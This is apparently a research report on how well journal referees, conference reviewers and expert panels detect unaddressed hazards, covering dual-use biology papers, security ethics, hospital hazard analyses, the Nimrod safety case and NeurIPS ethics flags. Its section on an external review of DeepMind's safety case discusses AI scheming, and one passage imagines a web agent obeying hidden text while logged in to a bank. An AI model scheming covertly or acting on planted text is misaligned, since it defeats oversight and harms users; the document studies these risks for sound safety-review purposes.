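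There is some evidence for both readings. The head of the institute that distributed much of the US government's biodefence money reportedly said that nobody had ever looked back at a project funded by the National Institutes of Health and judged its funding or publication improper. But the mousepox researchers argue that other scientists' earlier papers, and their own later ones, also indicated how to make viruses more lethal. Those papers attracted little attention. In a 2007 survey of American scientists interested in the life sciences, nearly one in six said they had changed their research in some way because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those contacted completed the survey, and worried scientists were probably more likely to answer, but this is still far more concern than the journals' figures suggest.

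Rappert suggests several reasons why reviews find so little. Reviewers consider one paper at a time, and most papers add only a little to earlier work, so authors can reply that the dangerous part was already public. Judging the risk means guessing who might misuse a result, how and when, and few biologists know anything about such people. Editors also tend to take the benefits of research for granted while expecting evidence of the risks, so a referee who notices a hazard could still have trouble persuading an editor that it matters.

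Many journals have had no procedure for reviewing hazards. *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) describes a survey by Resnik and colleagues of 400 randomly chosen life-science journals. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% had a written dual-use policy and 5.8% had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use". More recently, Hurst and Bobier found policies at roughly half of top life-science journals but only 22% of top AI journals. The rise since Resnik's survey may be smaller than it looks, because leading journals are probably more likely than average to have a policy.

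### The H5N1 papers

In late 2011, *Science* and *Nature* each had a manuscript about H5N1, a bird flu virus. The two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had found that a mutated form of the virus could spread through the air between ferrets.

Biosecurity advisers and flu researchers recognized the danger. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the US board that had defined dual-use research of concern, reviewed both manuscripts and recommended publishing them without certain details. Forty flu researchers began a year-long moratorium.

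The board wanted the missing details to be available to people with a genuine need for them, but nobody had the authority to decide who qualified. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2014) points out that one group worked in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2018) explains that under a 1985 presidential directive, the US government could either classify fundamental research or leave scientists free to publish it, with no option in between. Classification was impractical because the groups had done the work in unclassified laboratories.

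In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) favoured publishing both papers in full once officials had worked out how to explain them to the public. The board reversed its position in March and supported publishing revised versions of both, although 6 of 18 members voted against one of them. It said new information made the work seem less immediately useful for causing harm and more useful for public health. In a letter that leaked to the press, one member complained that the board had sought a way out of a difficult situation more than a robust analysis of risks and benefits.

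The board's final decision may have been correct, but biosecurity review's best-known success at noticing a hazard still ended in publication, as did the others. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021) reports that editors and advisers also decided to publish papers on rebuilding the 1918 flu virus, on another bird flu virus called H7N1, and on making horsepox virus from synthetic DNA.

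Journals have held back details successfully when the authors agreed. In 2013 researchers described a new type of botulinum toxin that had no effective treatment. They consulted US government agencies, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* let them publish without the toxin's genetic sequence. According to a statement to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the journal handled two papers this way. The restriction was easier to manage than the one proposed for H5N1, since it applied to everyone and was meant to last only until an antitoxin existed.

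Review also changes papers in smaller ways. Imperiale and Casadevall write that editors faced with potentially dangerous virus research have almost always published it in full, but usually after asking for more detail about laboratory precautions. These requests improved disclosure and are close to what a referee would do about a missing hazard analysis. The editors often published an accompanying editorial, though it tended to emphasise the work's scientific value.

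### Preprints and AI-designed biology

Journals can screen only the papers they receive. Many biologists first post their work on bioRxiv, a preprint server that checks submissions quickly and without full peer review.

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much dual-use material there is among preprints. They narrowed 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 to 2,361 by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. A language model, GPT-4.1, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Of those, 232 averaged at least 3 on one or more criteria, and 114 did so on a criterion for dual-use research of concern.

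If the remaining keyword matches were similar, about 270 preprints, or 0.5% of the total, would meet the same standard. That is more than ten times the share of submissions that Nature Publishing Group flagged. This does not show that the editors missed nine hazardous papers in ten, because Sharma and colleagues gave the model only titles and abstracts and did not have experts check its judgements on a large scale. A second model gave the same 1,000 preprints an average score about a sixth as high. One preprint that GPT-4.1 flagged was about how bat coronaviruses spread to other species, which public health researchers have good reasons to study. Many of the 114 could be false alarms, and an editor would need specialists to identify them.

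AI-designed biology makes screening harder. Existing rules mostly list specific germs and kinds of experiment. Sharma and colleagues note that a new protein or genetic sequence designed by an AI model can fall outside both lists. A keyword search for known pathogens could easily miss it for the same reason.

The rules are also changing. A May 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to revise or replace the 2024 US policy, according to *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a web page from ASPR, the US government's health preparedness agency. This affects journals because some rely on government rules to define what authors must disclose. Under the publisher Springer Nature's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, authors should state whether their study is subject to consideration as dual-use research where relevant regulations exist. An author in a country without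 such regulations may have nothing to declare, even if the study is dangerous.

WHO discussed these problems with publishers and editors in September 2025. The meeting's report, *Governance of dual-use research*, lists differing definitions of dual-use research, researchers' lack of awareness, and the difficulty of assessing work that involves AI. It also mentions alternative publication routes. An author whose paper worries one journal's editors can send it to another journal or post it online.

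### Hazard statements in chemistry

Chemistry journals face a more immediate danger, because a reader might repeat an experiment and get hurt. The American Chemical Society tells authors in its journals to emphasise any unexpected, new or significant hazards in the work they report.

Referees should be better at judging these statements than at judging dual-use risks, because the methods section already describes the dangerous substances and conditions, and the referee may have handled the same substances. But the authors decide whether a hazard is significant enough to mention, so a paper without a warning is as ambiguous as a medical paper that does not mention side effects.

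Authors also don't always follow rules, as Blanco's trial showed for reporting checklists. To judge the chemistry rule, someone would need to check whether published papers report the hazards of their procedures.

A warning about laboratory accidents also does not cover misuse. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues showed that a machine-learning model could design new, highly toxic molecules. Running the model exposed nobody to dangerous chemicals, but someone else might use the results to make them. Springer Nature's dual-use policy, which includes chemical threats, fits such a paper better than a laboratory safety rule does.

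### Ethics sections at security conferences

Computer security researchers look for weaknesses in systems that other people depend on, so an excellent paper can also serve as instructions for an attack. Like AI, the field publishes mainly at conferences, and its reviewers work to similar deadlines.

Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), in *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, quote the rules of two leading conferences. USENIX Security required every paper for its 2025 meeting to include an ethics section. Authors had to consider the harm that could come from doing the research and from publishing it, and the organisers warned that they might reject papers whose authors had not done so, whatever the scientific quality. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy expected authors who found a vulnerability to tell the makers of the affected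 system, normally 45 to 90 days before publication. The paper had to explain what the authors had done or planned to do about the vulnerability. A research ethics committee checks papers that raise significant concerns and can contribute to a rejection.

To see what authors were writing before the USENIX requirement took effect, Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025, *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*) read all 1,154 papers from the four top security conferences of 2024.

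| | Papers | Papers that discuss ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Studies involving human subjects | 116 | 102 (88%) |
| All other papers | 1,038 | 213 (21%) |
| Total | 1,154 | 315 (27%) |

The 839 papers without any ethics discussion should not all be counted as omissions. Most of them contained proofs, proposed better designs or presented methods for finding vulnerabilities, and in 2024 the conferences recommended an ethics discussion only where it was relevant. Sri Ramulu and colleagues did not estimate how many of the papers needed one.

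The difference between the first two rows is more informative. Researchers who study people have established procedures to follow and know what to write about them. Researchers who do technical work mostly write nothing, although their work can be hazardous too. For example, a tool that helps programmers find vulnerabilities can also help attackers. Only 159 of the 1,154 papers discussed reducing risks or weighing them against benefits, which is the part closest to a hazard analysis.

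All of these papers had passed peer review, so the counts do not show how many others the conferences rejected or made authors revise because of ethical concerns. Cranor and colleagues recommend that conferences publish how many ethics reviews they carry out and the broad outcomes. These figures would be easy to compile but would not include hazardous papers that no reviewer flagged.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers, including reviewers and members of ethics committees. Several said they could judge only what authors chose to tell them. One thought reviewers could tell whether a paper addressed the ethical issues, but not whether the research had been done ethically. Another described reading cryptography papers outside their expertise and having to take the authors' word for how the mathematics would affect the world.

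Biology journals have the same problem when they ask authors to identify their own dual-use work. Rappert cites many studies in which few life scientists were aware of the destructive potential of their research. Authors who haven't thought of a hazard will not disclose it, and referees most need to notice the gap in those papers.

Some reviewers use the little power they have to press authors to explain their ethics clearly. One said they had rejected papers whose authors explained the ethical details badly, and another thought that failing to explain clearly why the research was ethical was itself an ethical problem. This puts the burden on authors, so reviewers don't have to discover the hazard themselves. It works less well if authors learn to write a standard paragraph, and one senior researcher opposed requiring ethics sections in every paper because they would become boilerplate.

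Reviewers also raise false alarms. One reviewer objected to an interviewee's paper because they wrongly assumed that students at the interviewee's university shared rooms, as students often do in the United States.

### The flawed Linux patches

The case that most changed security conferences involved a paper that was accepted even though peer review had raised a concern. Researchers wanted to know whether someone could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software, which anyone can offer to improve. They tested this by proposing flawed changes, or patches, to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. They did not ask for consent from the developers who had to check the patches.

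According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, the researchers had not realised that they were experimenting on people. During peer review they were advised to contact their institutional review board. The board decided that the project was not human-subjects research, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for its 2021 meeting. The researchers withdrew it after widespread criticism.

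The board decided whether the project fell under the rules for research on human subjects, but not the more important question of whether it was acceptable to use developers' time and put flawed code in front of them. The acceptance suggests that the conference treated the board's answer as good enough. USENIX Security's 2025 guidelines warn authors that review boards are not expected to understand security research well and that a board's approval may not satisfy USENIX Security.

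Interviewees in the 2025 study disagreed about what a conference should do with such a paper. Some wanted to reject it immediately, partly to avoid setting a precedent. Others argued that the harm had usually happened by then and the authors could publish elsewhere, so the conference should publish the paper and discuss its faults openly. This second argument is weaker when publication itself causes the harm, and the researchers agreed that a conference should not publish those papers.

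### Changed habits

Partly because of the Linux case, security conferences set up research ethics committees and gave reviewers a box for flagging papers, much like the ethics flag at AI conferences. Most interviewees who had dealt with these committees found them helpful, but one said members sometimes didn't know enough to assess the papers they received.

Authors' habits have changed as well. Some interviewees said their standard paper template now includes an ethics or disclosure section. Others had changed or abandoned projects. One researcher changed a method for measuring networks because it might have crashed old equipment, and another gave up a plan to replicate sophisticated cyberattacks. Abandoned projects don't appear in a conference's statistics, so the small number of rejected papers may understate the rules' effect.

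It is hard to say how much peer review contributed to this. The interviewees had agreed to talk about ethics and probably cared about it more than most of their colleagues. Many said they had learned from advisers, colleagues and experience, and few had received formal training. The conferences' rules may have reinforced habits that were already spreading.

Telling a vendor about a vulnerability before publishing it is the most established of these practices, and 257 of the 1,154 papers mentioned doing so. It suits peer review well because researchers must take a specific step by a specific date, the vendor can fix the system before attackers read the paper, and a referee who sees a vulnerability in the results knows to look for the disclosure. However, researchers sometimes struggle to find out who maintains open-source software. The botulinum researchers had a comparable option, because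 an antitoxin would make the sequence less dangerous to publish. When no vendor can issue a fix and no treatment is being developed, a referee has no equally simple step to request.

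## How well do experts find gaps when the hazard analysis itself is under review?

Most of the reviewers described so far were judging a whole paper, and few had training in finding hazards. Studies from safety engineering give a better idea of how well reviewers could do with a method, enough time and clear instructions to look for what could go wrong.

Nobody has a complete list of a real system's hazards, so researchers either have two teams analyse the same system separately and compare their lists, or check a list against things that have gone wrong.

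### Two teams, one system

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service where pharmacists monitor patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One team used HFMEA, a hospital version of FMEA. The other used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which facilitators ask what would happen if each step of the work went wrong. Each team had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, all new to these methods. The same experienced facilitators led both workshops on the same day, using the same diagram of the service's work.

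| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other team's list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly covered by the other team's list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other team's list | 33 | 42 |

If a partial match counts as half, the HFMEA team found 37% of the SWIFT team's risks, and the SWIFT team found 32% of the HFMEA team's. Potts and colleagues estimate from this overlap that about 190 risks may exist, of which the two teams together would have found about 58%. The estimate is rough because it treats all risks as equally easy to think of. It is also hard to tell whether two differently worded risks are the same, and the two researchers who matched the lists agreed only moderately at first (kappa 0.48).

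Some of the risks the teams missed were serious. The HFMEA team gave its highest rating to 12 of the problems it wanted to analyse further. The SWIFT team fully identified none of these, partly identified five, and missed seven, including recording an incorrect dose. Yet nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

The lists might have differed because of the methods, the length of the workshops or the people. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) studied two hospital teams that used the same method, FMEA, to analyse how two antibiotics were prescribed, given and monitored. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists, so each team again found about a third of the failures the other found.

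Shebl and colleagues also compared the teams' results with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of a type the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine involved doses that patients never received. The teams had left out this type of failure even though it was the one most commonly reported with these drugs.

It is also risky for a reviewer with little time to check only the failures with the highest scores, because a serious hazard can easily rank below a minor one. FMEA multiplies scores for severity, probability and detectability, so a failure that scores 3, 8 and 8 gets the same product, 192, as one that scores 8, 3 and 8. Shebl and colleagues point out that these scores are rankings, and that multiplying rankings makes no mathematical sense.

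Teams in the chemical industry may do much better. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reports that it had pairs of equally expert teams carry out a HAZOP of the same unit at several sites. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed only 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other had found. If the teams' misses were independent, each team would have found about 95% of all the major scenarios. But the company is reporting on its own experiments, and teams with similar training may share blind spots. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques*, a case study of oil and gas facilities, argues that hazard reviews do not identify everything, as investigations of past disasters show, and that a "check the box" mentality persists despite this.

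Experience probably explains part of the difference. The hospital staff were using an unfamiliar method, whereas HAZOP teams can draw on long experience of similar plants. Someone reviewing a new kind of AI agent has no such experience.

### Blind spots that both teams share

Two teams can also miss the same hazard because they start from the same description of the system. At the warfarin service, earlier investigations and interviews had shown that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services. Both teams largely missed these risks because their diagram covered only work that the service controlled. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the staff take blood samples.

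Comparing the teams' lists could not have revealed these gaps. The same could happen with the invented web agent paper. If the paper describes its system as a language model and leaves out the browser and the user's accounts, two panels that accept this description could both overlook what happens when the agent reads hidden text while logged in to a bank.

Reviewers also start with the authors' list of hazards, while the hospital teams started without one. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes something closer to review. A facilitator at a UK centre listed 34 ways lung radiotherapy could go wrong. A team from several professions then discussed the list, removed two items and added four. At the warfarin service, by contrast, the HFMEA team identified 42 risks that the SWIFT team had not listed. The radiotherapy list may have been more complete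 to begin with. But the fault-tree experiments suggest that reading a list makes people less likely to think of what it leaves out, so reviewers would probably find more gaps if they made their own list before reading the authors'.

### Does a newer method find more?

STPA is supposed to find hazards that older methods miss, especially in software. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) trained 21 students in STPA, FMEA and fault trees, and divided them into three groups. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students had to identify safety requirements, meaning what the software must do or avoid doing to prevent harm.

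| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The students reported about 36% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA and took 23% longer. The percentages in the top row add up to 100%, so they compare how much the students produced with each method. They don't measure what share of the full set of requirements the students found, which could be high or low even with STPA. The types in the second row came partly from a book by Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, and this may have favoured her method.

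Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a case study in which Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the aviation industry's standard process for an aircraft wheel brake. They used STPA to identify hazards that the standard process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. But Leveson invented STPA and probably applies it unusually well, so an ordinary reviewer might find fewer hazards.

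Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods, since each team found important hazards that the other had missed. Combining methods is not common practice in radiation therapy, where 49 of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* used a single method.

### The Nimrod safety case

In many industries, the hazard analysis supports a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A reviewer then has to check the argument and evidence as well as the list of hazards.

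The best-known failure of a hazard analysis review involved the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking or overflowing fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave's executive summary, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of these was H73, the fire hazard from the hot pipe. BAE Systems did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. The project team did not read the reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

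The Nimrod case is therefore poor evidence of what expert reviewers can find. The hazard was numbered and labelled as not fully assessed, so anyone who read the reports could have seen the problem. The case is better evidence that a required review by a qualified organisation may barely happen. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which made the safety case seem like paperwork.

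*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave also criticises military safety cases in general for giving minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and says that auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance.

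Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who had described the same problem several years earlier, in evidence to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. The inspector said that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Peer reviewers would make the same mistake if they checked only that an AI paper has a hazard section.

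Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would not begin by assuming the system was safe, and keeping them short and easy to understand. He also wanted front-line operators and maintainers to have a major role in writing them.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both a high level of stealth and some situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm this way. It used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

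*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outsiders reviewed that safety case. Together they had experience in safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and testing AI models, although some had never worked on a safety case. Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

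They used a method called Assurance 2.0, which breaks a safety case into claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments connecting the two. Reviewers look for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine a claim if left unanswered. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

The team first studied the method. Each member then read the safety case alone and wrote down any concerns. Next, the team examined the case's purpose and scope, checked its structure and logic, and built a model of the system that DeepMind seemed to be describing. Members brainstormed ways the system could cause severe harm and worked out four of them in detail. They looked up the cited literature, weighed the test results and searched for counterexamples. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments for why the safety case might not justify deployment.

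| What the reviewers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Unclear whether DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment or published it as research |
| Type of harm | No definition of "severe harm" |
| System | Unclear whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and safeguards |
| Setting | "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
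| Hazards | Three threats described in prose, with no structured log and no argument that the list was complete |
| Evidence | Tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about the tasks tested, but weak support to claims about real use |
| Expiry | No measurable conditions under which the case would stop being valid |

Most of these gaps are omissions. Like Chauvin's novices, the reviewers could compare the document with guidance on what it should contain.

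Finding other problems took more independent thought. DeepMind had assumed that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, even though no one was hiding anything. Another of their examples is weaker, because the 2012 software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million, below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe harm.

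Some findings may also be false alarms. The reviewers applied the standards for a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document for one. If it was exploratory research, DeepMind had less reason to include a full hazard log or a formal assessment of the remaining risk. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This helps to counteract the authors' bias in favour of their own argument, but it probably also produces more objections that turn out not to matter. Nobody had a complete list of the real gaps, so we cannot tell what share of them the team found.

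Much of the benefit came early, when the members read the case separately. Between them, they noted many of the problems that they later developed, and they could see that the case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance noticed more. A few early doubts got lost in the later work, such as the objection that DeepMind treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part. A conference might therefore get a useful share of the benefit by having a few experienced people read separately, although the members here had studied what a safety case should contain in the week before they read this one.

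### The process they recommend

Barrett and colleagues recommend choosing a team to suit the case, with an experienced leader. Reviewers new to the work should practise on a small safety case that another team has already assessed, and compare results. Everyone should then read the real case independently, so that the first opinion they hear doesn't influence them, and the leader should divide the detailed work by expertise.

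Reviewers should also identify possible routes to harm and decide which parts of the argument look weakest before they read the developer's views on these questions. They can then compare their answers with the developer's and look into the differences. Group discussion comes afterwards.

The review should run over several rounds, with the developer answering questions and supplying what is missing. Barrett's team had no such exchange with DeepMind and spent much of its effort reconstructing information that DeepMind might already have had. The team writes that with closer contact it could have quickly rejected the case for problems it found very early, and asked for the missing material before going into detail. A conference could save time in the same way on a paper with no hazard analysis.

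They advise developers to state which decision the case supports, which version of the system it covers, where it is weakest and what would invalidate it. They also suggest naming the organisation as the author instead of individual employees, partly because people find it uncomfortable to give and receive criticism.

### How much better, and at what cost

Expert reviewers should be far better than ordinary referees at noticing when a hazard analysis is missing or token. Ordinary review panels at medical journals flagged inadequate harms reporting in about 10% of cases, while every member of Barrett's team noticed on first reading that the safety case was incomplete.

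The advantage is less certain when a careful analysis leaves out one important hazard. Each hospital team found only about a third of the hazards the other team listed, close to the share of planted errors *BMJ* referees found. The two tasks are very different, and many of the hospital hazards were minor. Still, a single team of knowledgeable people can miss a serious hazard after hours of searching. The consultancy's figure of about 95% for major accidents at chemical plants is the most optimistic estimate, and it comes from experts working on a familiar kind of system.

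Even the short SWIFT workshop took ten hours of participants' time, not counting the facilitators' time or the time spent preparing the diagram. Hospitals struggle to find this much time to analyze their own safety. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a six-month study in hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 topics and completed analyses of 8. They dropped 7 because participants had no time.

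The DeepMind review took about four person-months, or roughly 600 hours, for one round of comments on one document. That is more than 300 times as long as an untrained *BMJ* referee spent on a paper. Reviewing 100 conference papers this way would take about 33 people working full time for a year. Nuclear Restoration Services' *Review of Hazard Evaluation and Consequence Assessment (HECA) Report* (2025) records a contract worth £49,289.84 before tax for professional review of a single hazard report from the Dounreay nuclear site in Scotland.

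Barrett's team could not have learned which tools Gemini could use inside Google, or who supervised it, by spending more hours on the review. For the strongest kind of review, they want trusted reviewers to run tests themselves, read records of what the model did and watch the safeguards working. Where that is impossible, they ask at least for detailed descriptions of the system and its setting, sample logs, examples of failures, and evidence that the safeguards were in use. Developers could show confidential material to trusted reviewers under controlled access. A NeurIPS referee starts with one anonymous PDF, although assessors who work inside AI companies may get some of this access and evidence.

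## How well do AI conference reviewers flag papers with unaddressed harms?

Barrett's team spent three months on one document about risk, while referees at AI conferences consider harm alongside the mathematics, experiments and writing of several papers. Some conferences have published how many papers their referees flag for ethics review, and at NeurIPS 2021 two committees separately judged the same 882 papers. These records come closest to measuring how well AI referees notice unaddressed harm.

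Ethics flags are only a rough guide to missing hazard analysis, because reviewers use them for many purposes. A reviewer might flag a paper for underpaid data workers, a copyright problem or a dataset collected without consent, as well as for a dangerous application.

### From impact statements to a checklist

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a statement on the work's possible consequences for society, good and bad, although researchers with very theoretical or general work could write that this did not apply to them. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the organisers asked reviewers to check whether the statement was adequate but did not reject papers on that basis alone. Reviewers could also flag ethical concerns, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers. Only 13 papers reached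 the advisers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

NeurIPS required impact statements for one year. According to *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021), the next program chairs concluded that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. They replaced the statement with a checklist, on which authors said whether they had discussed potential negative impacts. Authors could put that discussion anywhere in the paper, but NeurIPS (2021) began counting it towards the page limit, which rose from eight pages to nine, so discussing harms now left less space for experiments.

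NeurIPS drafted a Code of Ethics in 2022 and adopted it in April 2023. Under the code, authors should communicate the known or anticipated consequences of their research. They should also consider whether people could foreseeably use the technology to injure or kill, and take concrete steps against security risks. These expectations are fairly close to a hazard analysis requirement, but authors do not have to grade severity or likelihood.

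NeurIPS's 2026 submission rules are looser than the code might suggest. Authors don't need a "broader impacts" section, although they should still consider potential harms. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the main reviews as the "sole decision-making process" for acceptance. The main reviewers are supposed to keep the code in mind, so an unaddressed harm can still count against a paper if one of them notices it and considers it important.

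### What happens when an author answers "no"

NeurIPS rejects any paper submitted without its checklist. The checklist in the 2026 template, on the writing website Overleaf, includes a question on whether the paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justify their answer in a sentence or two. Those who answer "no" or "N/A" should explain why the work has no societal impact or why the paper does not address it, but in general neither answer is grounds for rejection.

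The template's questions about the paper's claims and the reproducibility of its experiments include a warning that answering "no" "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". Its questions about societal impact and safeguards on risky releases include no such warning, so an author short of time has more reason to worry about a missing training detail than a missing hazard analysis.

"N/A" is also ambiguous, because NeurIPS defines it as either "not applicable" or "not available". The justification might show which one the author means, but NeurIPS makes the justification optional in its separate web guide to the checklist.

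The rule on checklist answers is lenient for a good reason. If "no" led to rejection, authors would write "yes" and point to a token paragraph. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about potential harm, which protects those who admit that their work is dangerous. Unfortunately, the lenient rule also protects authors who admit that they haven't thought about potential harm.

Suppose the invented web agent paper answers "no" and explains that it leaves societal impact to future work. A NeurIPS reviewer can ask for an analysis under "Limitations" or tick the ethics flag, and can also lower the paper's overall score. On the 2026 form, a score of 5 or 6 is for papers with "no unaddressed ethical considerations", while a paper with unaddressed ones is an example of a 1. The definitions of 3 and 4, the borderline scores, do not mention ethics. Reviewers who all notice the same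 omission could therefore give very different scores, depending on whether they think it counts as an ethical consideration.

Other conferences also leave much to the reviewer's judgment. On the ICML 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), the ethics flag is optional. Reviewers who tick it can explain the problem in a text box and choose from a list of concerns, which includes privacy and inappropriate applications but not missing hazard analysis.

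ACL Rolling Review handles submissions for computational linguistics conferences. Its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) list a missing ethics section among the common reasons for incorrect flags. Reviewers may mention the omission to the editor handling the paper, but they should flag the paper for a full ethics review only if they believe it has specific ethical issues.

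That rule saves ethics reviewers from reading hundreds of harmless papers. But it means a reviewer has to identify the hazard the authors left out before asking an expert to look for one.

For its 2026 evaluations and datasets track, NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers to flag a paper only if it appears to raise an ethical issue that they don't feel confident enough to assess or suggest a remedy for. Reviewers who know what to do should put their advice in the ordinary review. This is a sensible use of experts' time, but the number of flags will understate how many problems reviewers notice.

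### What authors wrote

Most authors complied with the 2020 requirement. Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and found that the authors had effectively opted out in 185 (10%). The opt-out rate was 25% in theory and 2% in applications, which is reasonable because theoretical work usually has fewer direct uses. The average statement was 169 words. The shortest were just "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3.

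These figures measure compliance better than analysis. Ashurst and colleagues counted every statement of more than 60 words as an attempt, and an author can easily write 60 words that would fit any paper. In one shorter statement, researchers wrote that their method "brings risk" and did not elaborate. Statements also emphasized benefits, with an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". Some of the thin statements may have come from confusion, since the official guidance was limited, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021).

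When the statement became optional, most authors stopped writing one. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara et al., 2022) searched the accepted papers from 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9%. The search seems to have worked well, because a check of a dozen of the remaining papers found no missed discussions.

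Liu and colleagues then closely read a random sample of 231 of these discussions. Authors wrote about malicious users in 33 (14%), often mentioning the same few dangers, such as deepfakes, fake news and surveillance. They discussed benefits in 84 (36%), although NeurIPS had asked them to focus on harms. They proposed a way to reduce harm in 26 (11%) and had put one into practice in only 5 (2.2%).

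If the sample is typical, about 4% of all papers accepted in 2021 included a proposed or implemented mitigation in their discussion of impact. Others may have described safeguards elsewhere in the paper, where the search would not have found them.

Neither team judged which papers needed an analysis, and many of the 2020 statements were probably unnecessary, so the drop from about 90% to 33% does not mean that more than half of the papers lacked an analysis they needed. The studies do show how little reviewers could rely on authors to bring up a hazard, and that papers with very thin discussions regularly passed review.

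### Two committees, 42 flagged papers

The best figures on what reviewers flag come from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* by Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), who ran that year's process. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The most common concerns were inappropriate applications and impact (52 papers) and privacy and security (51). Another 47 flags were for research integrity issues such as plagiarism, a category included by mistake in the list of concerns.

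In the experiment, two committees reviewed 882 of the submissions and disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them. Bengio and colleagues report how many of these papers each committee flagged and how many both flagged, and the rest of the table can be calculated from those numbers.

| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
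| First committee did not | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

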